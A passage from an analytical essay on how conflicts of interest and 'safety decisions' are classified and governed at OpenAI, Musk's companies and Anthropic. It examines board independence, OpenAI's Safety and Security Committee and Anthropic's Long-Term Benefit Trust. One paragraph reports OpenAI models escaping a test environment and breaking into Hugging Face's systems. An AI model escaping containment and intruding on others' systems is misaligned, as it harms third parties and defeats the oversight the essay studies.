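Taylor said the bankers' experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses. That explains why he wanted them, but not whether a customer can be an independent director. Stock exchange rules would probably allow it. Under the New York Stock Exchange's 2% test, a bank with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year without disqualifying its chief executive. The conflict is also fairly narrow. A customer wants low prices and good service, so his interests conflict with OpenAI's when it negotiates with his bank or sets prices for similar clients, but he has no obvious reason to favour Altman in a deal with Helion. Recusal from those commercial decisions may be enough, as long as someone identifies them when they come up.

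### Musk on both sides at SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

Musk clearly has an interest in deals among his own companies, but it is hard to find directors who can judge those deals independently of him.

In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Musk controlled both companies. A higher agreed value for xAI gave its shareholders a larger share of the combined company and left SpaceX's other shareholders with a smaller one. Neither company was listed then, so Nasdaq's requirement for an independent review did not apply.

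Some investors later questioned what SpaceX had acquired. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* described a letter arguing that staff departures, and Musk's statement that xAI needed rebuilding, might justify testing whether xAI's assets had lost value. The letter also criticized SpaceX's filing for not discussing such a test. A write-down would give shareholders a reason to ask who had approved the price, though it would not prove that the merger terms were unfair, since the assets could have lost value after the merger.

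Tesla was also involved because it had bought shares in xAI. The merger converted them into about 19 million SpaceX shares, less than 1% of the company, according to ChainCatcher's *SpaceX IPO prospectus reveals deep intertwining with Musk's companies*. They would have been worth about $3.1 billion at the maximum price of $162 a share in SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

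The companies also trade with one another. *The secrets revealed in SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) lists these dealings:

- xAI paid Tesla about $731 million between the start of 2024 and February 2026.
- SpaceX bought $506 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2025.
- SpaceX bought $131 million of Tesla's Cybertrucks in 2025, at the manufacturer's suggested retail price.

The retail price is some reassurance that SpaceX did not pay more per truck than the public would. It does not show why a rocket company needed $131 million worth of them, or whether such a large buyer should have received a discount. If Tesla was struggling to sell the trucks, the purchase could have helped Tesla at SpaceX's expense even at the retail price, and an audit committee that checked only the price would miss this.

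Antonio Gracias, another SpaceX director, has sat on the board since 2010 and runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Business Reporter describes three leases of AI equipment, together worth about $20.2 billion, between Valor and subsidiaries tied to xAI. SpaceX or its affiliates guaranteed all three. Gracias was one of the two directors who did not vote when Tesla bought SolarCity. He has a clear interest in the leases, but the board would also have to decide whether his long association with Musk gives Musk a conflict in them.

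SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, so Nasdaq now requires an independent review of deals like these. The expected chair of the audit committee, Randy Glein, is a venture capitalist who became a director in February 2026 after more than 16 years as an observer at board meetings. SpaceX classifies him as independent. His long experience may help him spot a bad deal, but he has also worked for years alongside Musk, whose deals he would review. Musk has run SpaceX since he founded it, so every director joined under him, and Coles, Daniel and Naveen's measure of co-opted directors cannot be used to identify a more detached reviewer.

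Musk also controls 85% of the votes, according to Semafor. A director who refused him could lose her seat, and other shareholders could do little about it. Before the offering, CII (2026), the association of institutional investors that had criticised Delaware's SB 21, wrote to SpaceX about its governance, mentioning its controlled-company status, its move to Texas and a bylaw on arbitration. Exchanges don't require a controlled company, in which one person or group has more than half the votes, to have a majority of independent directors, but they do require an independent audit committee. Arbitration normally sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, so a shareholder's challenge to a director's independence might not produce a public opinion like the one in *Ayers*.

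Stockholders can still use Delaware's courts for some older claims. In June 2024 Tesla stockholders sued Musk there, alleging that he had set up xAI as a competitor and diverted talent and resources to it. If an engineer leaves Tesla for xAI, there may be no contract between the companies for an audit committee to review, so the harm the stockholders alleged could occur without a related-party transaction.

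### Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers

At Anthropic, the main financial conflicts on record involve outside companies more than executives' personal investments. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon and Google had billions of dollars at stake in the company. According to an announcement from GIC (2026), a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic had agreed to buy up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic also agreed to use chips in the data centres of SpaceX, which is therefore both a competitor and a supplier.

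Anthropic published many of these contracts when it filed for its share offering in October 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that suppliers were also lending Anthropic money and buying its shares, on terms tied to chip deliveries and revenue. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would become about $1.09 billion after a year. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

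Amazon's contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%. If Anthropic overpaid Amazon by $100 million for computing power, Amazon would gain $100 million as a supplier and, with a 12% stake, lose about $12 million as a shareholder. Amazon would be in a similar position to Larry Ellison when Oracle bought NetSuite, but with a much stronger incentive to favor overpayment.

Such a supplier may not count as a related person. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, and Item 404's 5% test counts only voting stock. A supplier that owned 12% of Anthropic entirely in Class N shares would therefore not be a related person under that test, and Nasdaq's rule would not require the audit committee to review the supplier's contracts. The supplier might still qualify on another ground, such as voting shares it held earlier.

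There is a reasonable case for this result. One aim of a conflict rule is to limit a supplier's power over the board, and shares without votes give a supplier little such power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists six directors in office before the offering, and none of them worked for Amazon or Google. The suppliers' influence comes from contracts on which Anthropic depends for money and chips, and recusing a director would not reduce it.

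Investors can see from the published contracts who the suppliers are and what they have promised. Anthropic blacked out the price of its chips, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and several prices at which debt could be converted into shares, so investors cannot check whether it got a good price. SEC rules allow a company to remove information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial, and Anthropic initially decides for itself what meets that test.

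According to Anthropic, a company owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. That voting share may make the founders' company a controlling stockholder under Delaware's amended statute. If so, Anthropic's deals with it would need the extra approvals that the safe harbors require.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also has lasting authority to vote shares that belong to two charities. If stockholders had to approve a deal in which he had an interest, someone would have to decide before the vote whether those shares counted as disinterested. The charities might have nothing to gain from the deal, but if he cast their votes, counting them as disinterested would defeat the purpose of excluding interested votes.

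Anthropic says it designed the Trust to insulate its members from a financial interest in the company, which would avoid one kind of conflict. Weinberg, a technology reporter, cites a source who said the trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares. A fee of that size could matter to some trustees, but it does not rise with Anthropic's share price.

A trustee who owns no Anthropic shares may still have a financial interest in the company's decisions. The trustee could hold stock in Amazon, whose value partly depends on Anthropic, or in a competitor. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and a trustee with an ordinary index fund may soon own a few of them without choosing to. Excluding everyone with such a fund would be excessive, so a workable rule must separate trivial holdings from important ones. The Trust's agreement was still private in early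 October, but Anthropic filed it with the other contracts later that month, so outsiders can now read its terms.

In the table, "unknown" marks a point that the filings, testimony and press reports described above do not settle.

| | OpenAI | Tesla and SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be disclosed? | To investors, nothing under Item 404. What executives must tell the board: unknown | Deals above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest | The same, but a supplier with only non-voting shares may not be a related person |
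| How is a conflict defined? | Text of the policy: unknown. Independent directors may have no tie that "could compromise their judgment" | Item 404 defines the deals that need independent review | Item 404 for deals. Trustees should be "financially disinterested" |
| Who determines it? | The PBC board decides who is independent, and an audit committee reviews conflicts. Who screens proposals first: unknown | The audit committee or another independent body reviews reported deals. Who screens contracts first: unknown | The same. Who screens contracts first: unknown |
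| What is public? | The California agreement and the existence of a policy and committee. Findings on Helion: unknown | The parties and amounts in reported deals. Reasons for approving the xAI merger: unknown | Major supplier contracts, with key prices removed, and the Trust's agreement |

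## When a decision counts as a safety decision

Recusing one person does little about a mission conflict because the conflict may affect the whole board. Most corporate definitions of a conflict of interest also leave out mission conflicts. OpenAI has tried to address them, first in 2019 by restricting who could vote and then in 2025 by agreeing to restrict what directors could consider. Both rules apply only to certain decisions, so someone has to decide which decisions they cover.

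### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019 under the control of the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the new company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The announcement gave payouts to investors and employees as its one example.

Payouts are easy to classify, because money that goes to investors is no longer available for the mission. A launch date is harder to classify, because a director with a stake could sincerely argue that an early release would benefit both investors and the mission by putting a useful product in people's hands and paying for more safety research. A colleague without a stake might still see a conflict. The announcement named nobody to settle such a disagreement. If the whole board settled it, directors with a stake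 would help decide whether the rule excluded them.

The rule covered any decision where the interests *might* conflict, which could include almost every price, product and contract. But it applied only to directors with stakes in OpenAI itself, so an investment in one of OpenAI's suppliers would not have barred a director from voting.

### How the label changes the directors' duty

Paragraph 8 of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General limits what directors of the for-profit arm, the PBC, may consider on "safety and security issues". Directors ordinarily balance stockholders' interests against the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or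 any other interest". The agreement does not repeat the voting rule.

Suppose the safety staff want to delay a model by three months, which would cost OpenAI $3 billion in revenue. The same directors, with the same facts, must ignore the stockholders' loss if the delay counts as a safety issue but weigh it if the delay counts as an ordinary question of product timing.

The label also affects who decides, because the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has powers only over safety and security:

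| Paragraph | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Which issues those are |
| 9 | The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions | Which actions need approval |
| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives its regular information | Whether the SSC's other members sit on both boards |
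| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | At what point the SSC must review a model |
| 14 | Within a year, one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Whether everyone else sits on both |
| 21 | Directors on both boards take annual training on their duties to each | What a director should do when the duties pull apart |

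Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, obtained largely similar commitments. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Before the restructuring, OpenAI promised that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". Its account of the finished structure, *Built to benefit everyone*, describes the mission and commercial success as advancing together. If they always did, it would hardly matter whether a decision counted as a safety decision, because directors would reach the same answer under either duty.

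That belief could also bring money back into a safety decision. A director might argue that the lost $3 billion would have paid for research the mission needs, and so count it as a loss to the mission rather than to stockholders. Paragraph 8 does not clearly forbid this. The argument may be right, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from concern for the share price.

### Who applies the label

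The agreement doesn't fully define a safety and security issue, but the term includes all actions and decisions of the SSC's members in that role. The committee can therefore probably bring a matter under the mission-only duty by taking it up. But it can't take up a matter it hasn't heard about, such as a change to a model that a manager treats as routine and refers to nobody. Enron's chairman similarly couldn't rule on Kopper's interest in Chewco because nobody told him about it.

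The limits of the committee's authority are also uncertain. Paragraph 9 describes the committee as overseeing safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment". The full list of its powers is in a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024, and the approval right is in a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. OpenAI had to give the contract to the Attorney General, so he may know much more about the definition than the public does.

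Paragraph 8, by contrast, covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which sounds wider than developing and deploying models. On that reading, some decisions would oblige the directors to think only of the mission but would not need the SSC's approval.

The agreement does not specify who has the last word in a disagreement about whether something is a safety issue. By contrast, if the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what staff and resources the nonprofit needs, paragraph 13 provides that the nonprofit board's determination "shall control". In practice, the PBC's staff will usually classify a matter first, and its lawyers, its board or the SSC may reconsider it. As with director independence, the Attorney General could take a dispute to court only if he learned of it.

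The nonprofit can also replace the PBC's directors "at any time", according to OpenAI. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so an appeal from one board to the other would go to nearly the same people. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. That concern is reasonable, since two separate boards could deadlock over a launch, and directors who never see the business might misjudge the risks. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the nonprofit's directors largely defer to Altman, although that is a journalist's judgement and hard to test.

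Stockholders have some power over the directors who decide what counts as a safety decision. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the original plan, explains that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove PBC directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. A director who kept calling launches safety issues might therefore lose her seat. But the threat is limited because the nonprofit held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. If it voted against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have had to be in favour.

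Even a director who serves only on the nonprofit's board oversees an organisation whose 26% holding was worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Nobody on the committee would personally receive the gain, so the incentive is probably weaker than that of owning shares, but a larger endowment would pay for more charitable work that the directors care about.

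### Four decisions near the boundary

The agreement most clearly covers the release of a new model. Paragraph 11 lets the SSC halt a release, and paragraph 9 mentions deployment. The agreement less clearly covers smaller changes to a model already released. OpenAI might loosen the model's restrictions, connect it to customers' bank accounts or open it to younger users without calling any of these a release. Each could create more risk than a new model with modest abilities. The SSC could still review such a change as part of deployment, provided somebody recognised that it raised a safety issue.

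An internal test of an unreleased model is part of "model development", so the SSC can clearly oversee how OpenAI runs such tests. Whether any particular test needs the committee's approval is arguable. A developer may run thousands of tests, and part-time directors cannot approve each one. Staff therefore have to pick out the dangerous ones, which makes them the first to judge whether running a test counts as a safety decision.

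In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". That was a safety decision in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether the SSC heard about it at the time. Paragraph 8 binds the PBC's directors. The responders were not directors, so the mission-only duty would have applied only if someone had taken the matter to the board or the committee.

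OpenAI's documents differ in how fully they cover models that only its staff use. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, includes these models. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework largely covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, but it carries clearer legal penalties, because California can fine OpenAI for breaking it.

A defence contract is harder to classify because it combines several decisions. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed it. The price and length of such a contract are commercial decisions. If the contract removes a safeguard or puts a model into a weapons system, that looks like deployment with a safety risk, and the SSC's approval right should apply. Other terms, such as who may inspect how the military uses the model, fall between the two. The word "security"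 does not settle how to classify the contract, because in the agreement it may mean protecting models from theft and misuse, not national security.

If OpenAI classified the whole contract as a sale, the directors could weigh the revenue when deciding on the contract's safeguards. If it classified the whole contract as a safety issue, they would have to negotiate the price without regard to stockholders, which seems odd. A sensible reading would treat the safeguards and the price separately, but the agreement does not require this.

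Lobbying has the weakest coverage. Suppose a state proposes a law requiring outside tests before every major release, and OpenAI must decide whether to oppose it. The law concerns safety, and the decision arguably falls under paragraph 8's broad phrase about the OpenAI enterprise. But lobbying is not developing or deploying a model, so the SSC probably has no approval right. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the mission-only duty does not explicitly extend to lobbying. If the duty doesn't cover lobbying, directors may consider what the tests would cost stockholders when they decide what safety rules to ask for.

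AI developers sometimes lobby for stricter rules. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive, because a large developer can afford audits more easily than a small rival can. Whether directors were allowed to consider that advantage would depend on whether the lobbying was classified as a safety decision.

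### The committee's record

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for information had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's testimony under oath is the best public evidence that the SSC's power is real, because a committee that existed only on paper would have had no delays to describe. It is weaker evidence of how much the committee is willing to make the company sacrifice. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the SSC acted. A two-day delay to finish a report would be very different from a two-month delay that let a competitor launch first. An absence of pushback could mean that executives respect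 the committee, or that it has not yet asked for a large sacrifice.

The coalition's September review rates OpenAI "compliant" on the SSC's power to halt releases but "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to consider only the mission. It bases the second rating on the year's safety incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. That inference is weak because directors who consider only the mission can still misjudge a risk, and staff can make a mistake that no director knows about. Showing a breach of paragraph 8 would require evidence of what the directors considered, such as minutes showing that they weighed a delay against revenue.

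The coalition's questions about staffing are stronger. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help them oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been giving his view of oversight. But a committee without staff depends on the PBC to tell it what is happening, including which decisions raise a safety issue.

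After the incident, OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework and that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. In August it kept some training and testing on hold until it had tightened security. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which could produce the first outside account of what the committee knew and when.

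On September 9, 2026, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so his appointment met the requirement in paragraph 14 several weeks before the deadline. It also gave the committee a second member who owes no duty to the PBC's stockholders.

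In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives a subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. His main concern is that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, which could happen inside a company before it releases anything. On that view, the most important safety decisions may concern internal training runs and tests, which the agreement covers less explicitly than releases. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

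Christiano remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that in his government job he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The rule on evaluations is easy to apply, because nobody has to decide whether a test of a competitor's model might affect OpenAI. Deciding what else is "OpenAI-related" takes more judgement, because a proposed government standard for every AI developer, for example, would affect OpenAI without mentioning it.

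OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than 13 months after the agreement. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to explain how OpenAI interprets "safety and security" and how the SSC has used its powers. Outsiders would learn more about what counts as a safety decision from even one list of the decisions that went to the committee, with the reasons, than from the agreement.

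Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. Kolter's two delays are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but they don't refute it, because a tension that a company never labels as a safety issue would not lead to a delay.

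### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic has no equivalent of paragraph 8, so it has no mission-only category of decisions. Its directors do the same balancing in every decision, whether it concerns a dangerous model or an office lease. As a result, nobody can avoid a mission-only test by relabeling a decision. The drawback is that the directors may always consider stockholders' interests, even when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

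Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to choose most of the people who do the balancing. The Trust's powers differ from the SSC's in several ways:

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Who serves on it? | Directors of the nonprofit | Trustees who are meant to have no financial stake, and who choose their successors |
| Can it halt a release? | Yes | Its voting rights include no such power, but it elects most of the board |
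| What is it told in advance? | The chair receives what the PBC's board regularly receives, and any further safety information the board gets | Certain key actions by the company, under the terms published in 2023 |
| Can it classify a decision? | Probably, by taking up a matter within its remit | Its voting rights include no such power |
| Who can change its powers? | The nonprofit, which must notify the Attorney General of material changes | A supermajority of stockholders without the trustees' consent, under the 2023 terms |

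Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, opens with a summary stating that the Trust can stop company decisions. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement describes a narrower power. The Trust's special shares let it elect and remove a majority of the directors but generally carry no other voting rights. The summary may only mean that the Trust can stop a decision through the directors it chooses.

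The company's certificate of incorporation requires the advance notice, as the Trust's designers explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Notice gives the trustees time to object, but not the power to block anything. It is unclear whether a model launch would count as a "key" action, so the company may have to classify the launch before the trustees hear about it. If the trustees disagree with a release, their main remedy is to replace directors, probably after the model is out. The prospect of being replaced could still make directors more careful before a release.

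Even the Trust's power to choose directors is limited. The Trust fills four of the seven seats, and the founders' votes fill the other three. But the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one "designated" seat and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If employees side with the founders, the Trust can be sure of only three seats, and the disputed seat decides which side has a majority.

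KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. The Trust's own power therefore allows an executive to join the committee that can challenge the Trust's choices. Such a check can be defended, because trustees who choose their own successors could also lose sight of the mission, and employees may notice that sooner than investors would.

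One vacant board seat can change who decides whether to release a model. In a pseudonymous post, loops explains that before the public offering the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie on the board. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant at the time, so if the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Amodei would have decided.

The terms for changing the Trust have attracted the most suspicion. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the Trust's designers, who call the stockholders' power to amend it "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. That power is useful if trustees behave recklessly, but investors could also use it after a costly safety decision. The public offering may have made that harder. If the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot reach the supermajority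 without the founders. Founders and investors acting together would threaten the Trust more than investors alone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health leader, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. They are probably well equipped to judge whether a director is honest and capable. Recognising that an obscure training decision is a safety decision takes different knowledge, which they would have to get from Anthropic's staff or outside advisers. Two directors elected by the Trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee. These two may see such decisions before the trustees do, but as directors they still have to balance safety against stockholders' interests.

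### Who declares that OpenAI has reached AGI

OpenAI once gave its nonprofit board the job of applying another label with large consequences: the board was to determine when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the declaration would have cut off a major investor from the most valuable systems, and Microsoft had a strong reason to oppose it. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, so the board would have gained control by declaring that the company had reached it.

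In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This moved part of the decision outside the company, which the California agreement does not do for safety issues. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could bargain for a neutral check. The public had no comparable part in that negotiation, although the two attorneys general negotiated on its behalf over safety. The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it would have had no role if OpenAI had reached AGI and chosen not to announce it.

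Little now seems to depend on a formal declaration of AGI, and the panel may never have to rule on one. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, as Not For Private Gain noted in 2025, and the nonprofit has no special right to govern AGI beyond the SSC's approval right and the power to choose directors. In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again, so that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

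The question has become less hypothetical. In an August 2026 interview that Not For Private Gain cites, Altman predicted that before 2027 OpenAI would be running a system in-house that met his own idea of AGI. Under the old terms, that could have changed who controlled the system and who could sell it. The SSC's power over such a system now depends on whether a particular test, training run or release counts as a safety and security issue.

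OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, contains another promise that depends on how something is classified. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Someone at OpenAI would first have to conclude that a competitor was ahead, close to AGI and trustworthy. OpenAI has not publicly named the person or body that would decide this, and its stockholders would lose heavily if the promise were found to apply. The PBC has adopted the Charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

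## Rules that would make the determination harder to capture or narrow

A company that wants better conflict determinations can change what triggers them, who makes them, who can reopen them and who is told the result. The seven rules below make such changes. Their thresholds and deadlines are illustrative.

| Rule | Failure it mainly answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed conflicts | Narrow definition | Indirect for financial ties, none yet for safety decisions |
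| A determining body free of the insider's appointees | Capture | Statistical studies of boards, and court cases |
| A second body that can reclassify | Both | Largely untested |
| A log that an outsider samples | Both | One close analogy |
| A staff channel | Matters that nobody refers | Case histories |
| An advance ruling | Capture | A recent Texas law with little record |
| Publication | Both | Statistical studies of insider deals |

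None of those studies measured conflict determinations directly, so even the best evidence is indirect.

### Presumed conflicts

One rule would treat listed matters as conflicts unless the determining body clears them in writing, with specific reasons, before anyone negotiates. For financial conflicts, the list could cover any deal with a firm if a director, an executive or a close relative of either owns more than 1% of it or sits on its board. For mission conflicts, it could cover model releases, loosened safeguards, tests of dangerous abilities, military contracts and lobbying on safety laws.

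The list is a minimum, and an open standard applies to everything else, so a contract with a cousin or a close friend could also count. The Model Business Corporation Act's closed list would exclude such a contract. The 1% threshold would cover an 8% stake in a supplier, which the SEC's Item 404 can exclude.

Hwang and Kim's work on social ties supports keeping the open standard. The list may do little unless someone checks decisions against it. Federal judges had a clear rule, but nobody compared it with their cases, and some heard cases about companies whose shares they owned.

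The drawback is needless recusals and more paperwork. A chief executive with hundreds of investments could overwhelm the determining body, and tired members might clear everything on a form, much as Enron's managers signed approval sheets with the boxes already checked. But only investments in companies that deal with the developer matter, and a committee could properly examine as many of those as Sam Altman has. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he has stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion together.

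### A determining body free of the insider's appointees

Nobody should decide whether a person has a conflict if that person appointed them, pays them or can dismiss them. Everyone with an interest in the same outside company should leave together. The body that makes the decision should hire its own lawyer, whom management cannot dismiss.

OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras illustrates why directors with a stake in the same deal should leave together. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras, *OpenAI Report Card* notes. If the board decided one person at a time who had a conflict, Altman and D'Angelo could vote on each other's cases. The stakes alone do not show how the board handled the contract.

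This rule has the best support of the seven. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that independent directors appointed during a chief executive's tenure monitor that executive less closely. Enron chose a law firm that had worked on the deals under investigation, which shows why the body needs its own lawyer. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls for OpenAI to disclose whether its nonprofit board has separate counsel.

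The people who remain may know less about the business, and at some companies nobody would remain. At SpaceX, for example, every director joined under Elon Musk. The company could then bring in an outsider, such as a retired judge, for the conflict determination alone. The outsider would only have to decide whether a person's interest in a contract might affect his judgement, which does not require expertise in the company's business.

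### A second body that can reclassify

A rule could let the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or any two members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, classify any matter as a conflict or a safety decision by written notice. The company would pause the matter for up to 14 days, and the new classification would stand unless a court overturned it.

This would confirm and widen a power the SSC probably already has, while Anthropic's trustees would need a new right. The power would be safest in each company's certificate of incorporation, since Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's existing contractual rights would survive a public offering.

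Zico Kolter testified that the SSC twice formally asked for releases to be delayed, which is some evidence that a second body will use its powers. But the committee already knew about those releases. Reclassification matters most when the first body has called a decision routine, and there is little record of a second body stepping in in those cases.

Executives could reasonably object that a determined chair might stop anything by calling it a safety decision. A two-week limit and a duty to give reasons would reduce that risk. Reclassifying a decision changes who makes it and what they may consider, without dictating the result. But the second body would still have to hear about the matter before it could act.

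### A log of "no conflict" findings

Anyone who clears a matter, including a lawyer who screens contracts, would record their reasons, the facts they knew and the people involved. This goes further than the IRS sample policy, which does not require reasons. Once a year, an outsider would read a random sample of these records and publish how many findings they would have decided differently.

Random sampling works better for estimating how often the company makes mistakes than for catching a particular one. Suppose the log of the invented company from the first section held 32 wrongly cleared conflicts and 900 correctly cleared decisions. An outsider who read 50 random entries, and recognised every mistake among them, would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one mistake but only about a 5% chance of reading any particular entry. The outsider should therefore also read every entry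 above a set value.

The closest precedent concerns AI risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data when it checked Anthropic's judgement of whether its models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. An outsider can therefore usefully dispute a classification even when the decision behind it seems to have been harmless.

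Plaintiffs could also quote from a log. Some OpenAI staff reportedly stayed out of an internal channel about the Helion deal because they feared this, and people who expect a court to read their reasons may write vague ones. Requiring facts as well as reasons would help, because a fact such as "the director owns 3% of the seller" is hard to state vaguely. The record would also be useful to a company that later has to prove a deal was fair.

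### A staff channel

Any employee could ask the determining body's lawyer whether anyone had classified a particular matter, and would receive a written answer within ten days. The question would not pass through the employee's managers.

A reporting channel that went beyond management could have helped at Enron, where both the treasurer's complaint and Sherron Watkins's warning went to top executives. These cases suggest that a channel fails if it ends with management, but they don't show how often a better one would succeed.

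OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers potential misconduct and AI safety, bars retaliation and addresses reports to outside bodies. It does not clearly cover an honest misclassification, which may involve no broken law and only an uncertain danger. The policy encourages staff to speak up about anything that "feels off", so a sympathetic reviewer could accept a report of misclassification. Adding misclassification to the policy by name would make clear that such reports are covered.

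A reporting channel costs little to run, although some reports will be mistaken or malicious. Its main weakness is that the few employees who know about a chief executive's private deal usually depend on him. Anonymity protects them less when only four people could have written the report. The determining body could review those employees' pay and promotion for the following year, which would make retaliation harder but could also annoy their managers.

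### An advance ruling

For a large deal with an insider, the company could ask a court or an arbitrator to decide, before bargaining starts, whether there is a conflict and who is free of it. Texas's SB 29 lets a company ask only about the members of a committee it has already formed. A stronger version would also let the second body or a group of shareholders ask whether a matter the company had called ordinary involved a conflict.

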